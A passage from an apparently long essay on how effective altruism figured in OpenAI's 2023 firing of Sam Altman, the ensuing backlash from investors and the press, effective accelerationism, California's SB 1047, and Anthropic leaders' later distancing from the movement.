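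Lovely's argument convincingly counters the idea that the movement carried out the firing alone, but it does not establish why Toner and McCauley voted as they did. That requires evidence about what the directors knew and wanted.

### The first explanations

OpenAI's leaders gave several explanations in the first three days, which Platformer collected. At a staff meeting, Sutskever described the removal as necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took this to mean the board thought the company was moving too fast. On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a "breakdown in communication". On Sunday, Shear wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement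 on safety".

Lightcap was helping to push for a new board and needed to calm employees and customers, so he had reasons to rule out anything alarming. Shear's denial is somewhat more credible because he owed his job to the directors and had little reason to protect Altman. But he had just arrived and probably knew only what the directors had told him.

Journalists soon offered two other explanations. On 22 November, reports linked the firing to Q*, a secret research project on mathematical reasoning. Q* could reportedly solve grade-school problems and had reportedly worried some researchers. In December, *The Washington Post* reported that complaints of abusive behaviour by Altman had been a major factor. The directors' later statements fit the *Post*'s account far better than the Q* explanation.

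### The WilmerHale review and Toner's reply

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors were added. According to OpenAI's summary, the firing came from a loss of trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

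That summary counts against the theory that the directors wanted to slow AI down. But its conclusion about Altman is narrow, since conduct that didn't require dismissal could still have justified it. The firm also reported to directors who would have restarted the crisis if they had found against him. *The New Yorker* later revealed that WilmerHale had produced no written report, which surprised many employees. Altman recalled that new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too removed from the review to judge it.

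On a podcast in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board, including the plan to release ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She said he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these were working. She also said that two executives had told the board about what they called "psychological abuse" and had supplied screenshots of Altman lying and manipulating people. That month Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and of internal safety rules. They concluded that governments should regulate AI companies, because the companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

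Both women had lost their seats and had reputations to defend. They also had some reason to stress dishonesty, because it was easier to justify to the public as grounds for a firing than the speed of research. But they described specific events that other people could confirm or deny.

### Sutskever's memo

The best evidence about motive is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote in the autumn of 2023, before anyone had to defend the firing in public. It opened with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever wrote it after the outside directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent it only to them, using a form of disappearing email because he worried it might leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find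 a way to make them disappear". Sutskever thought the right response was "termination". He also wrote a second memo criticising Brockman.

Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and the deposition showed how heavily the memo relied on her. In it, Sutskever alleged that Altman had misled her about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go through the DSB, OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever had not asked Jason Kwon, the OpenAI lawyer whose opinion was in question. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed sending it there. He also alleged that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, has since denied that it fired Altman. The memo suggested several people the directors might question,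 but Sutskever knew of no attempt to do so. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever also had a personal grievance. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and Sutskever complained in one section of the memo that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would run. That could have made him more willing to believe the worst about Altman.

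Sutskever's testimony makes an alliance with effective altruists look unlikely. He had rarely spoken to Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he raised his concerns. In October Toner published a paper he remembered as praising Anthropic, which he thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. The memo also covered Dario Amodei's last months at OpenAI, when Amodei wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for not giving Amodei a clear answer, but thought the demands were unfair and that Altman should have refused them.

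By the time of the deposition, Sutskever had left OpenAI to found his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he had a reason to avoid damaging the company. This makes his criticism of its chief executive more credible.

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation based partly on a dossier of about 70 pages, which Sutskever and others had compiled for the board from internal messages, documents and photos. The dossier may include the memo about Brockman. In it, they accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the magazine also drew on memos by Amodei. He had made similar complaints years earlier, but he now ran OpenAI's main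 competitor, so his account is the least impartial.

### The testimony of 2026

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, so his lawyers spent a lot of time on the firing. The jury heard from most of the people at the centre of it.

Murati's testimony was hard on both Altman and the board. She said that Altman had created "chaos" and told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, Futurism reported. Sutskever's memo had lacked this sort of first-hand account. Yet Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify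 the firing more fully. She feared that the company would fall apart. Toner complained that Murati would not tell her own team how much her evidence had contributed to the decision. In Toner's view, Murati wanted to know how the wind was blowing and "didn't realize that she was the wind", as quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. She said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She repeated that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*). Zilis, then a board member, confirmed that directors had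 been extremely concerned about the lack of communication. She is not a neutral witness, because she now works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley described the board's worries as "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. She said Altman's behaviour had caused repeated crises, and she described a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty. She thought OpenAI's nonprofit structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. The directors doubted they could believe Altman, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

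TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to the firing. It also reports that Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. The lie, which came soon after Toner's paper, gave Toner a personal reason to distrust Altman, and all the outside directors could check it by asking McCauley.

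Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he switched sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* quotes him calling the switch a "Hail Mary". His reversal therefore doesn't mean he had stopped believing what he wrote in the memo. His shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion by then, so saving the company also served his financial interests.

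Altman denied being dishonest, saying there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk's claims concerned the company's charitable purpose and its money, so the verdict did not decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

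### A slowdown, a loss of trust, or both

If the directors fired Altman because effective altruists wanted to slow AI down, we would expect Toner or McCauley to have started the process, the private documents to focus on the speed of research, and the new chief executive, Shear, to have had orders to reduce it. Some evidence, including the merger talks, fits this explanation. Shear had said that September that he wanted AI development to go much more slowly. When OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembers it, that this would be consistent with the company's mission.

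Most of the evidence does not suggest that effective altruism caused the firing. Sutskever started the process, D'Angelo probably asked for the screenshots, and Murati supplied them. The memo's central complaint is about lying. Shear announced that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Sutskever's anger about the pace of development is better documented than any other director's. He was reportedly furious that month when OpenAI launched customisable chatbots, an early step towards AI agents. If fear of rapid progress influenced the vote, it may have come mainly from Sutskever, who had no known ties to effective altruism.

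A simple loss of trust in Altman would explain most of what the directors wrote and said. Murati, Sutskever and the two effective altruists disagreed about safety, yet they all described the same habits in him. Many of their complaints had nothing to do with safety, including those about a startup fund, a quarrel between researchers and a false claim about another director.

However, dishonesty alone does not explain why the directors chose to dismiss Altman when Murati wanted him to keep his job. She had supplied much of their evidence and had seen more of his behaviour than the outside directors had. They may have disagreed partly because she ran the company day to day and could see how the firing would harm it. The directors may also have had more to fear from false information than she did.

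The mixed explanation predicts this. OpenAI's outside directors met occasionally and got most of their information from the chief executive. If they ever had to decide whether a powerful system was too dangerous to release, they would be relying on what he said about its safety tests. Someone who thinks such a decision could affect humanity's survival will find a chief executive's lies much harder to tolerate than someone who thinks the company makes useful software. On this view, lies about safety reviews should have mattered especially. Such lies appear in Toner's 2024 account, the memo and Murati's testimony, and McCauley almost explicitly connected Altman's honesty to the rising stakes.

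The mixed explanation fits Toner and McCauley best, and Sutskever fairly well. D'Angelo's reasons are the least clear of the four. The mixed explanation is harder to disprove than the other two, because almost any complaint about Altman can be framed as a safety concern. Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's mission, so witnesses had a reason to link their complaints to that mission. But the memo and Toner's podcast interview came before the trial.

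Effective altruism therefore seems to have contributed two of the four votes needed to fire Altman, and part of the reason those two directors, Toner and McCauley, took his conduct so seriously. Neither the accusations nor the person who first made them came from the movement. Even its influence on Toner and McCauley is hard to isolate, because under OpenAI's charter every director's first duty was already to humanity. A director who had never heard of effective altruism but took the charter literally might have voted the same way.

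## Late 2023 and 2024: how AI developers turned on the movement

By 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's directors fired Altman, investors, founders and journalists were blaming effective altruism. Most of the evidence about the directors' reasons came out later.

### Investors, founders and the press

Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, was the harshest of the well-known critics. In an essay for The Information, he wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked the idea that a job title like Toner's qualified anyone to oversee a startup. According to Semafor, he had told a conference the week before the firing that people "get hung up on structure". He evidently saw no danger then in a nonprofit board controlling his investment.

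Khosla went further in December, once Altman was back and the investment was safe. Robison (2023), *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says...*, reports him saying that the directors had applied "the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions", and that sentient AI was about as likely as an asteroid to kill everyone. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher, puts the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million. The median AI researcher puts the chance of AI causing an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, which is 50,000 times as high. Khosla gave no argument for this comparison. He thought China was a much more serious danger.

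Khosla attacked the movement, the board and the fear of extinction, but three other business leaders made narrower criticisms. Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board that March, called the firing a failure of governance but thought the risks of AI still deserved attention. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, drew the lesson "Don't have weird corporate structures". Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a mocking word for someone who wants to slow technology down.)

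The press linked the firing to effective altruism just as quickly. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, but thought it "a safe bet" that the affair would make effective altruism even less popular. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI* more confidently presented the firing as a sign of the movement's influence and Altman's return as a sign of its limits. A Forbes column republished as CEI's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* added that the movement's leaders were "all too prone to ethical lapses". That was a reasonable criticism of FTX, but nobody had accused Toner or McCauley of anything similar.

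The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) argued that the firing must have been about ideology because an executive had ruled out malfeasance. The memo and testimony described in the previous section contradict this, but few people outside OpenAI could have known that at the time. Platformer concluded that the directors were right to worry about the terms on which companies were building AI, but wrong about almost everything else. It regretted that people concerned with AI safety now looked like "laughingstocks".

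### Tallinn's criticism from inside the movement

Jaan Tallinn's criticism was harder for effective altruists to dismiss, because he had given millions to their organisations and invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. He told Semafor that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended.

Tallinn's words support only the narrower claim that a board that puts safety ahead of profit has power only while employees and investors go along with it, which OpenAI's employees and investors did not. Semafor presented his words as doubt about running companies on the movement's philosophy. Tallinn did not say that the directors' fears were wrong. Someone who accepts his point might want restraints such as laws, which a company cannot abandon when they become expensive. In its letter that March, the Future of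 Life Institute had already asked governments to impose a pause if the labs would not agree to one.

His remark also applies to Anthropic, which kept its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Platformer was therefore too pessimistic when it suspected that nobody else in the industry would try anything but "the path of least resistance" for a long time. OpenAI did move towards a more ordinary structure. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business, but it dropped that part of the plan five months later.

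### Effective accelerationism

The firing also brought new attention to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a group that had been making fun of effective altruism for a year and a half. Someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022. He later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. E/acc's followers wanted to develop AI and other technologies as fast as possible.

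That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out a more serious argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up. In their account, living things are good at this, intelligent ones are better, and a market economy does it on the largest scale. The two founders argue that regulators cannot predict such a complicated system, and that regulation reduces the variety of things people try. They borrow a theorem from evolutionary biology that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They conclude that people should let markets find uses for AI and should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

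The last step is the weakest, because an outcome that physics favours may still be bad for us. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed other living things. Humans also have no special place in the argument. The founders said they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and wrote that intelligence would have to move into machines to spread to the stars. Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT, called e/acc a dangerous ideology "inspired by replacing humanity with AI", as quoted in Roose, *The Automation Race*.

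Their position on safety research was milder than their slogans. The New Atlantis reports that both founders repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called "reliability engineering". They objected to letting fear guide technology and to giving governments or a few large companies control of it. Many effective altruists also worry about concentrated power, but most would accept some concentration to prevent a catastrophe.

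Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave effective accelerationism money and fame. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints". It described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology under names that began with "existential risk" and included "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Andreessen thus counted both critics of biased software and people who feared extinction as enemies, although the two camps had been arguing with each other for years.

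In the manifesto, Andreessen gives a rival answer to effective altruism's main question, how to do the most good. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that technology in a free market is philanthropic by 50 to 1. On this view, a founder does more good by building a company than by giving the profits away. However, the estimate is an average across past inventions, so it cannot be used to judge whether a particular new one might cause a disaster.

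Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". An effective altruist would want to weigh those deaths against the lives a delay might save. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then result in six million more deaths. But if the delay also cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million of the people now alive, in expectation. If it cut the risk by only 0.01 points, it would save 800,000, and the delay would not be worth it. The two movements disagree about these probabilities at least as much as about the value of life.

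E/acc was growing before the firing. Garry Tan, who heads the startup incubator Y Combinator, co-hosted a panel on it in September 2023, according to Mother Jones. On 6 November, hours after OpenAI's developer conference, hundreds of people danced at a San Francisco nightclub under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Altman had joked to Beff Jezos online that "you cannot out-accelerate me".

The firing added a story that outsiders could follow. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates the entry of "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) into the mainstream to the fight at OpenAI, and The Independent later used the same fight to introduce e/acc to its readers. Some of the attention also came from Forbes, which revealed on 1 December that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Altman's return was an odd victory for people who wanted AI to be open to everyone,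 since OpenAI kept its best models secret and depended on Microsoft.

### The charges and the replies

Semafor's article made the most careful case that the movement was insular. Its author had spent months studying AI safety groups and found them cut off from nearly everyone else who worked on the same problems. The groups warned, for example, that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, but they seldom drew on what biosecurity experts already knew. Lovely agreed that effective altruists should have more respect for experience and engage more with the wider world. He also pointed out that the article did not disclose that Bankman-Fried had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, with $10 million of the $25 million it raised before launch.

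The biosecurity example supports the charge less than it seems to, because Open Philanthropy had given millions of dollars to an established centre for health security at Johns Hopkins University. The charge is more convincing when applied to forums and fellowships, where people learned about AI mainly from others who already shared their worries.

Khosla's complaint about inexperience rested on his view that the best companies follow their founders, and that good founders do far more good than bad ones do harm. FTX is an obvious counterexample. Lovely recalls that in April 2018 some early employees at Bankman-Fried's trading firm, who were effective altruists, tried to force him out over his dishonesty and risk-taking, but lacked the power and resigned. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he remained a trustee of its American branch until 2019. OpenAI's directors did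 have the power to remove a founder they distrusted, but they used it badly. Their failure is a good argument for more experienced directors, but it does little to justify trusting founders.

The charge of unaccountable power is more serious. Nobody had elected the four directors, they could appoint their own successors, and they nearly destroyed a company with millions of users without giving a proper reason. The Daily Beast called them a "tiny group of doomsayers" who had hijacked OpenAI. A defender can reply that they had legal authority over the company and that its mission obliged them to put humanity ahead of investors. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that some extremely rich people had "defanged" a nonprofit because they disliked one of its decisions. Those people were also unelected. But this does not excuse the directors'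 silence, because anyone who claims to act for humanity owes people an explanation, and the directors did not offer a full one until six months later.

Critics also repeated Gebru's complaint that the movement neglected the harms AI was already causing. That is a fair description of its spending on AI, which went mostly to preventing catastrophes. Effective altruists answer that they look for neglected problems, and that very few people were working on extinction. Their answer was stronger in 2015 than in 2023, by which time the heads of all three leading labs had endorsed the concern. Fortune (2024) objected that donors calculate the return on their gifts while "nothing changes" about how their companies operate. It added that a movement dependent on individual generosity often loses to market forces, as it had at OpenAI. The Daily Beast made almost the opposite complaint, treating the movement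 as too powerful.

### The letter from OpenAI's staff

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter accusing the directors of incompetence and bad faith, and complaining that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations. People often cite the letter as proof that AI developers had rejected effective altruism, but it did not mention the movement, and an employee who feared that AI could cause human extinction could have agreed with all of it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, publicly called for the directors to resign, and six months later he left OpenAI because he thought it was neglecting safety.

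The signers had other motives too. The planned share sale valued OpenAI at about three times what it had been worth that spring, and employees' shares could have become worthless if the company fell apart. Many liked Altman and felt loyal to him. Employees could also watch the list of names grow over a single night and day, and each new signature made it more awkward to hold out. That December, Business Insider reported that some had felt pressure to sign. Nobody held a secret ballot with a question about effective altruism, which would have been much better evidence of what employees thought of it.

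### OpenAI after the firing

None of the directors who joined OpenAI's board over the following year had a known tie to effective altruism. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, along with Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety and robustness of AI, joined in August and soon chaired a committee that could delay the release of a model. The new board had more experience of large organisations than the old one.

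In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

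Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". He joined Anthropic later that month. Other people who left gave various reasons:

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | February | Lost confidence in the company, which he later compared to the builders of the Titanic |
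| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher, formerly at Bankman-Fried's Future Fund | April | OpenAI fired him for leaking; he said the document was harmless and that his warnings about security had angered managers |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | May | A new project; said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI |
| John Schulman | Co-founder who took over alignment work from Leike | August | Wanted to do more alignment research himself, at Anthropic; said OpenAI had supported such work |
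| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for AGI | October | Wanted to publish freely and be independent of the industry |

In August 2024, Kokotajlo, by then a critic of OpenAI, estimated that the number of people there working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. The total depends on whose work one counts as safety work.

None of them said they were leaving because colleagues disliked effective altruism. The clearest complaints, from Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo, concerned resources, priorities and trust in the leadership. Sutskever and Schulman spoke more kindly of OpenAI, but people who leave a company often do, and Sutskever still had a large financial stake in it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without fear of retaliation. Like Tallinn, the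 signatories had concluded that a company's promises about its own governance were not enough.

### The fight over SB 1047

The dispute between the two sides became more concrete in February 2024, when California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care and whose model then caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

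The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Some opponents pointed to the center's funding from Open Philanthropy and called the bill a project of effective altruists. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and Tan's Y Combinator organised a letter of protest from startups. Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that such rules should come from the federal government.

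The best objections were to the bill itself, not to who had funded its sponsors. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that companies would stop releasing models openly if they could be liable for what others did with them, which would hurt universities and small firms. Wiener replied with amendments. Anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a released model would become responsible for it, and startups that trained models for less than $100 million would have no obligations. Critics still thought it unwise to regulate a general technology because of disasters that had not happened, while supporters thought it would be worse to wait for one.

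AI developers disagreed about the bill, even within the same company. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked Newsom to sign it, although those three companies had fought it. The signers were a small share of the workforce, but they publicly backed a bill their employers opposed, which took more courage than signing the letter for Altman.

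Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based only on their size and cost, and might miss smaller models used in dangerous ways. But he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". California passed a narrower transparency law the following year.

### What the polls measured

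If the firing damaged effective altruism's reputation with the general public, polls should show it. Rethink Priorities, which has its own ties to the movement, surveyed American adults several times, asking whether they had heard of effective altruism and then checking whether their answers showed any knowledge of it. The check is necessary because about 8% claim to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which Rethink Priorities made up.

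| Survey | Sample | Claimed to know the term | Probably knew it | Clearly knew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | — | 2.6% |
| 6 October 2023 | — | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

The first row comes from *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, which recruited people through an online panel, and the second from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*. The latter was a response to a YouGov poll in which 22% of Americans called themselves familiar with the movement. Even after FTX and the fight at OpenAI, the great majority of Americans had never heard of it. The methods changed somewhat between surveys, so the small decline in the table may not be real.

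Opinion among people who knew the movement was mostly favourable. In *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those who clearly knew it were positive and 38% negative, but there were only 39 of them, so each figure has a margin of error of about 16 points. Nine people mentioned FTX, all of them negative. By early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 65–70% of those aware of the movement were positive, which is not a reliable change from the year before. Among people who had never heard of it and read a short description, the positive share fell from 64% to 57%, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

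These numbers don't support Roberts's bet that the OpenAI affair would make the movement less popular, at least with the public. They don't rule it out either, because Rethink Priorities changed how it asked about opinion over the years and has published no comparable figures from just before the firing.

Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) report in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* that effective altruists' satisfaction with their community averaged 6.77 out of 10 in the weeks after the firing, down slightly from 6.99 at the end of 2022. They think it may have fallen lower in between and then partly recovered, so the fight at OpenAI may not have caused the drop.

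No one seems to have polled AI developers about effective altruism before and after November 2023. When a reader of *Pulse 2024* asked for a survey of people in technology, a member of the research team said they would gladly run one if someone paid for it. The claim that developers turned on the movement is therefore based on essays, interviews, social media posts and the popularity of e/acc. Many of the loudest critics had invested in OpenAI or other AI companies, and several, including Andreessen, had stated their views before the firing. Engineers who still admired effective altruism had little reason to say so that winter. There is good evidence that attacking the movement by name became common and respectable among technology's leaders, but much weaker evidence about what ordinary engineers thought or whether anyone changed their mind.

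Researchers' views of the danger itself are better documented. In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put a 5% chance on advanced AI leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, the same as in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10% or more. About 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. The survey ended weeks before the firing, so it can't show whether the backlash changed researchers' views.

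A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, which Severin Field published in early 2025, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such arguments. People may become worried when they learn the arguments, or it may be that only people who are already worried look for them.

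## 2024 to 2026: lab leaders drop the label while people and money stay connected

Anthropic had closer ties to effective altruism than any of its rivals, so it had the most to lose once attacks on the movement became respectable in Silicon Valley. When journalists asked about the movement, Anthropic's leaders said they did not belong to it, but most of the connections remained.

### What Anthropic's leaders said

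In a March 2025 Wired profile of Anthropic, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not "identify with that terminology" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early and helps to write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Dario Amodei has also insisted in press interviews, including one with Vanity Fair, that he is not a member of the movement. AFP reported the same denial in The Standard in October 2026.

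Only Daniela Amodei can say what she identifies with, but her other two remarks are easier to check. She was being modest at best about her expertise, since she had been married for more than seven years to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main institutions. The movement was also not obviously out of date. Giving What We Can grew from about 4,000 members in 2019 to almost 11,500 by November 2026, according to Infobae. But using the movement's name in public had gone out of fashion, at least among people who ran technology companies.

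At least one of Anthropic's seven founders had used the label freely. In 2019 Ben Mann published a blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Another founder, Jared Kaplan, described much the same idea without the name in April 2025, a month after the Wired profile. He told an audience at the Hertz Foundation, which had paid for his and Dario Amodei's doctoral studies, about a car journey the two had shared as students. They had discussed "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good", he said, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

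The Wired interview took place about 18 months before a memo circulating in the White House named both Amodeis as builders of the movement's network, so pressure from the Trump administration cannot explain the denial in it. The more likely reason is FTX, whose founder had been the movement's most famous donor and Anthropic's largest early investor. The denials may also have been sincere, since someone who gave to GiveWell's charities in their twenties might feel little connection to what effective altruism had become by 2025.

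Daniela Amodei gave a more careful answer in a later profile, comparing herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" but have no political affiliation. The comparison fairly describes many people at the labs, and with it she acknowledged the overlap she had left out of her earlier answer.

### The dispute over candour

About two days after the Wired profile appeared, a pseudonymous user of the movement's main forum accused the company of dishonesty in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025). The title borrows its wording from the OpenAI board's charge against Altman. The post argued that Anthropic's leaders were being evasive about facts anyone could look up, and that this made it harder to trust them "when the stakes are higher". It did not ask Anthropic to call itself an effective altruist company.

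The post cited as evidence Dario Amodei's early pledge, the house he had shared with Karnofsky, the trustees who came from the movement's charities, and the early investments by Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. It added that Askell was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and that many early and senior employees called themselves effective altruists or had worked for the movement's organisations. Anthropic had also hired someone to lead work on the welfare of AI models, a subject that few people outside the movement discussed, and its first company value was about maximising good outcomes for humanity "in the long run".

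The trustees and the staff from the movement's organisations are good evidence that Anthropic drew people from effective altruism. The company value is much weaker evidence, since most founders who believed AI would transform the world might write something similar.

In the best reply in the comments, one commenter argued that past sympathy or friendship does not make someone a member. The pledges were more than ten years old, from a time when effective altruism was a small group mostly concerned with poverty. People can want to do good, and even give away a tenth of their income, without belonging to the social community called effective altruism. The commenter cited another early signatory, the 46th, who says the movement became too stupid for him years ago. He or she also doubted that Kanika Bahl, then a trustee, belonged on the list merely because her charity had received money on GiveWell's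 advice, since a charity with Catholic donors is not necessarily Catholic.

That reply is convincing about what the Amodeis call themselves, but less so about Askell's remark, which was about the organisation. A critic said that a reader who knew nothing about Anthropic would picture a company like Google, where you might occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. An Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement agreed that the quotations, taken in isolation, gave "a pretty misleading picture". The employee thought Anthropic had been influenced by the movement far more than almost any other large company, but far less than actual effective altruist organisations. The employee also thought almost anyone would look bad if a journalist searched their past statements for hypocrisy.

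Other commenters defended the leaders on narrower grounds. They argued that Wired had quoted only 44 words from two people, too little to show a pattern, and that people often express themselves badly in interviews. One compared Anthropic to a company that employs many Mormons but doesn't call itself a Mormon company. On this view, a chief executive or president has good reason not to tie the business to any social movement. But Daniela Amodei could have avoided doing so by saying that many of her colleagues admired effective altruism and that the company took no position on it.

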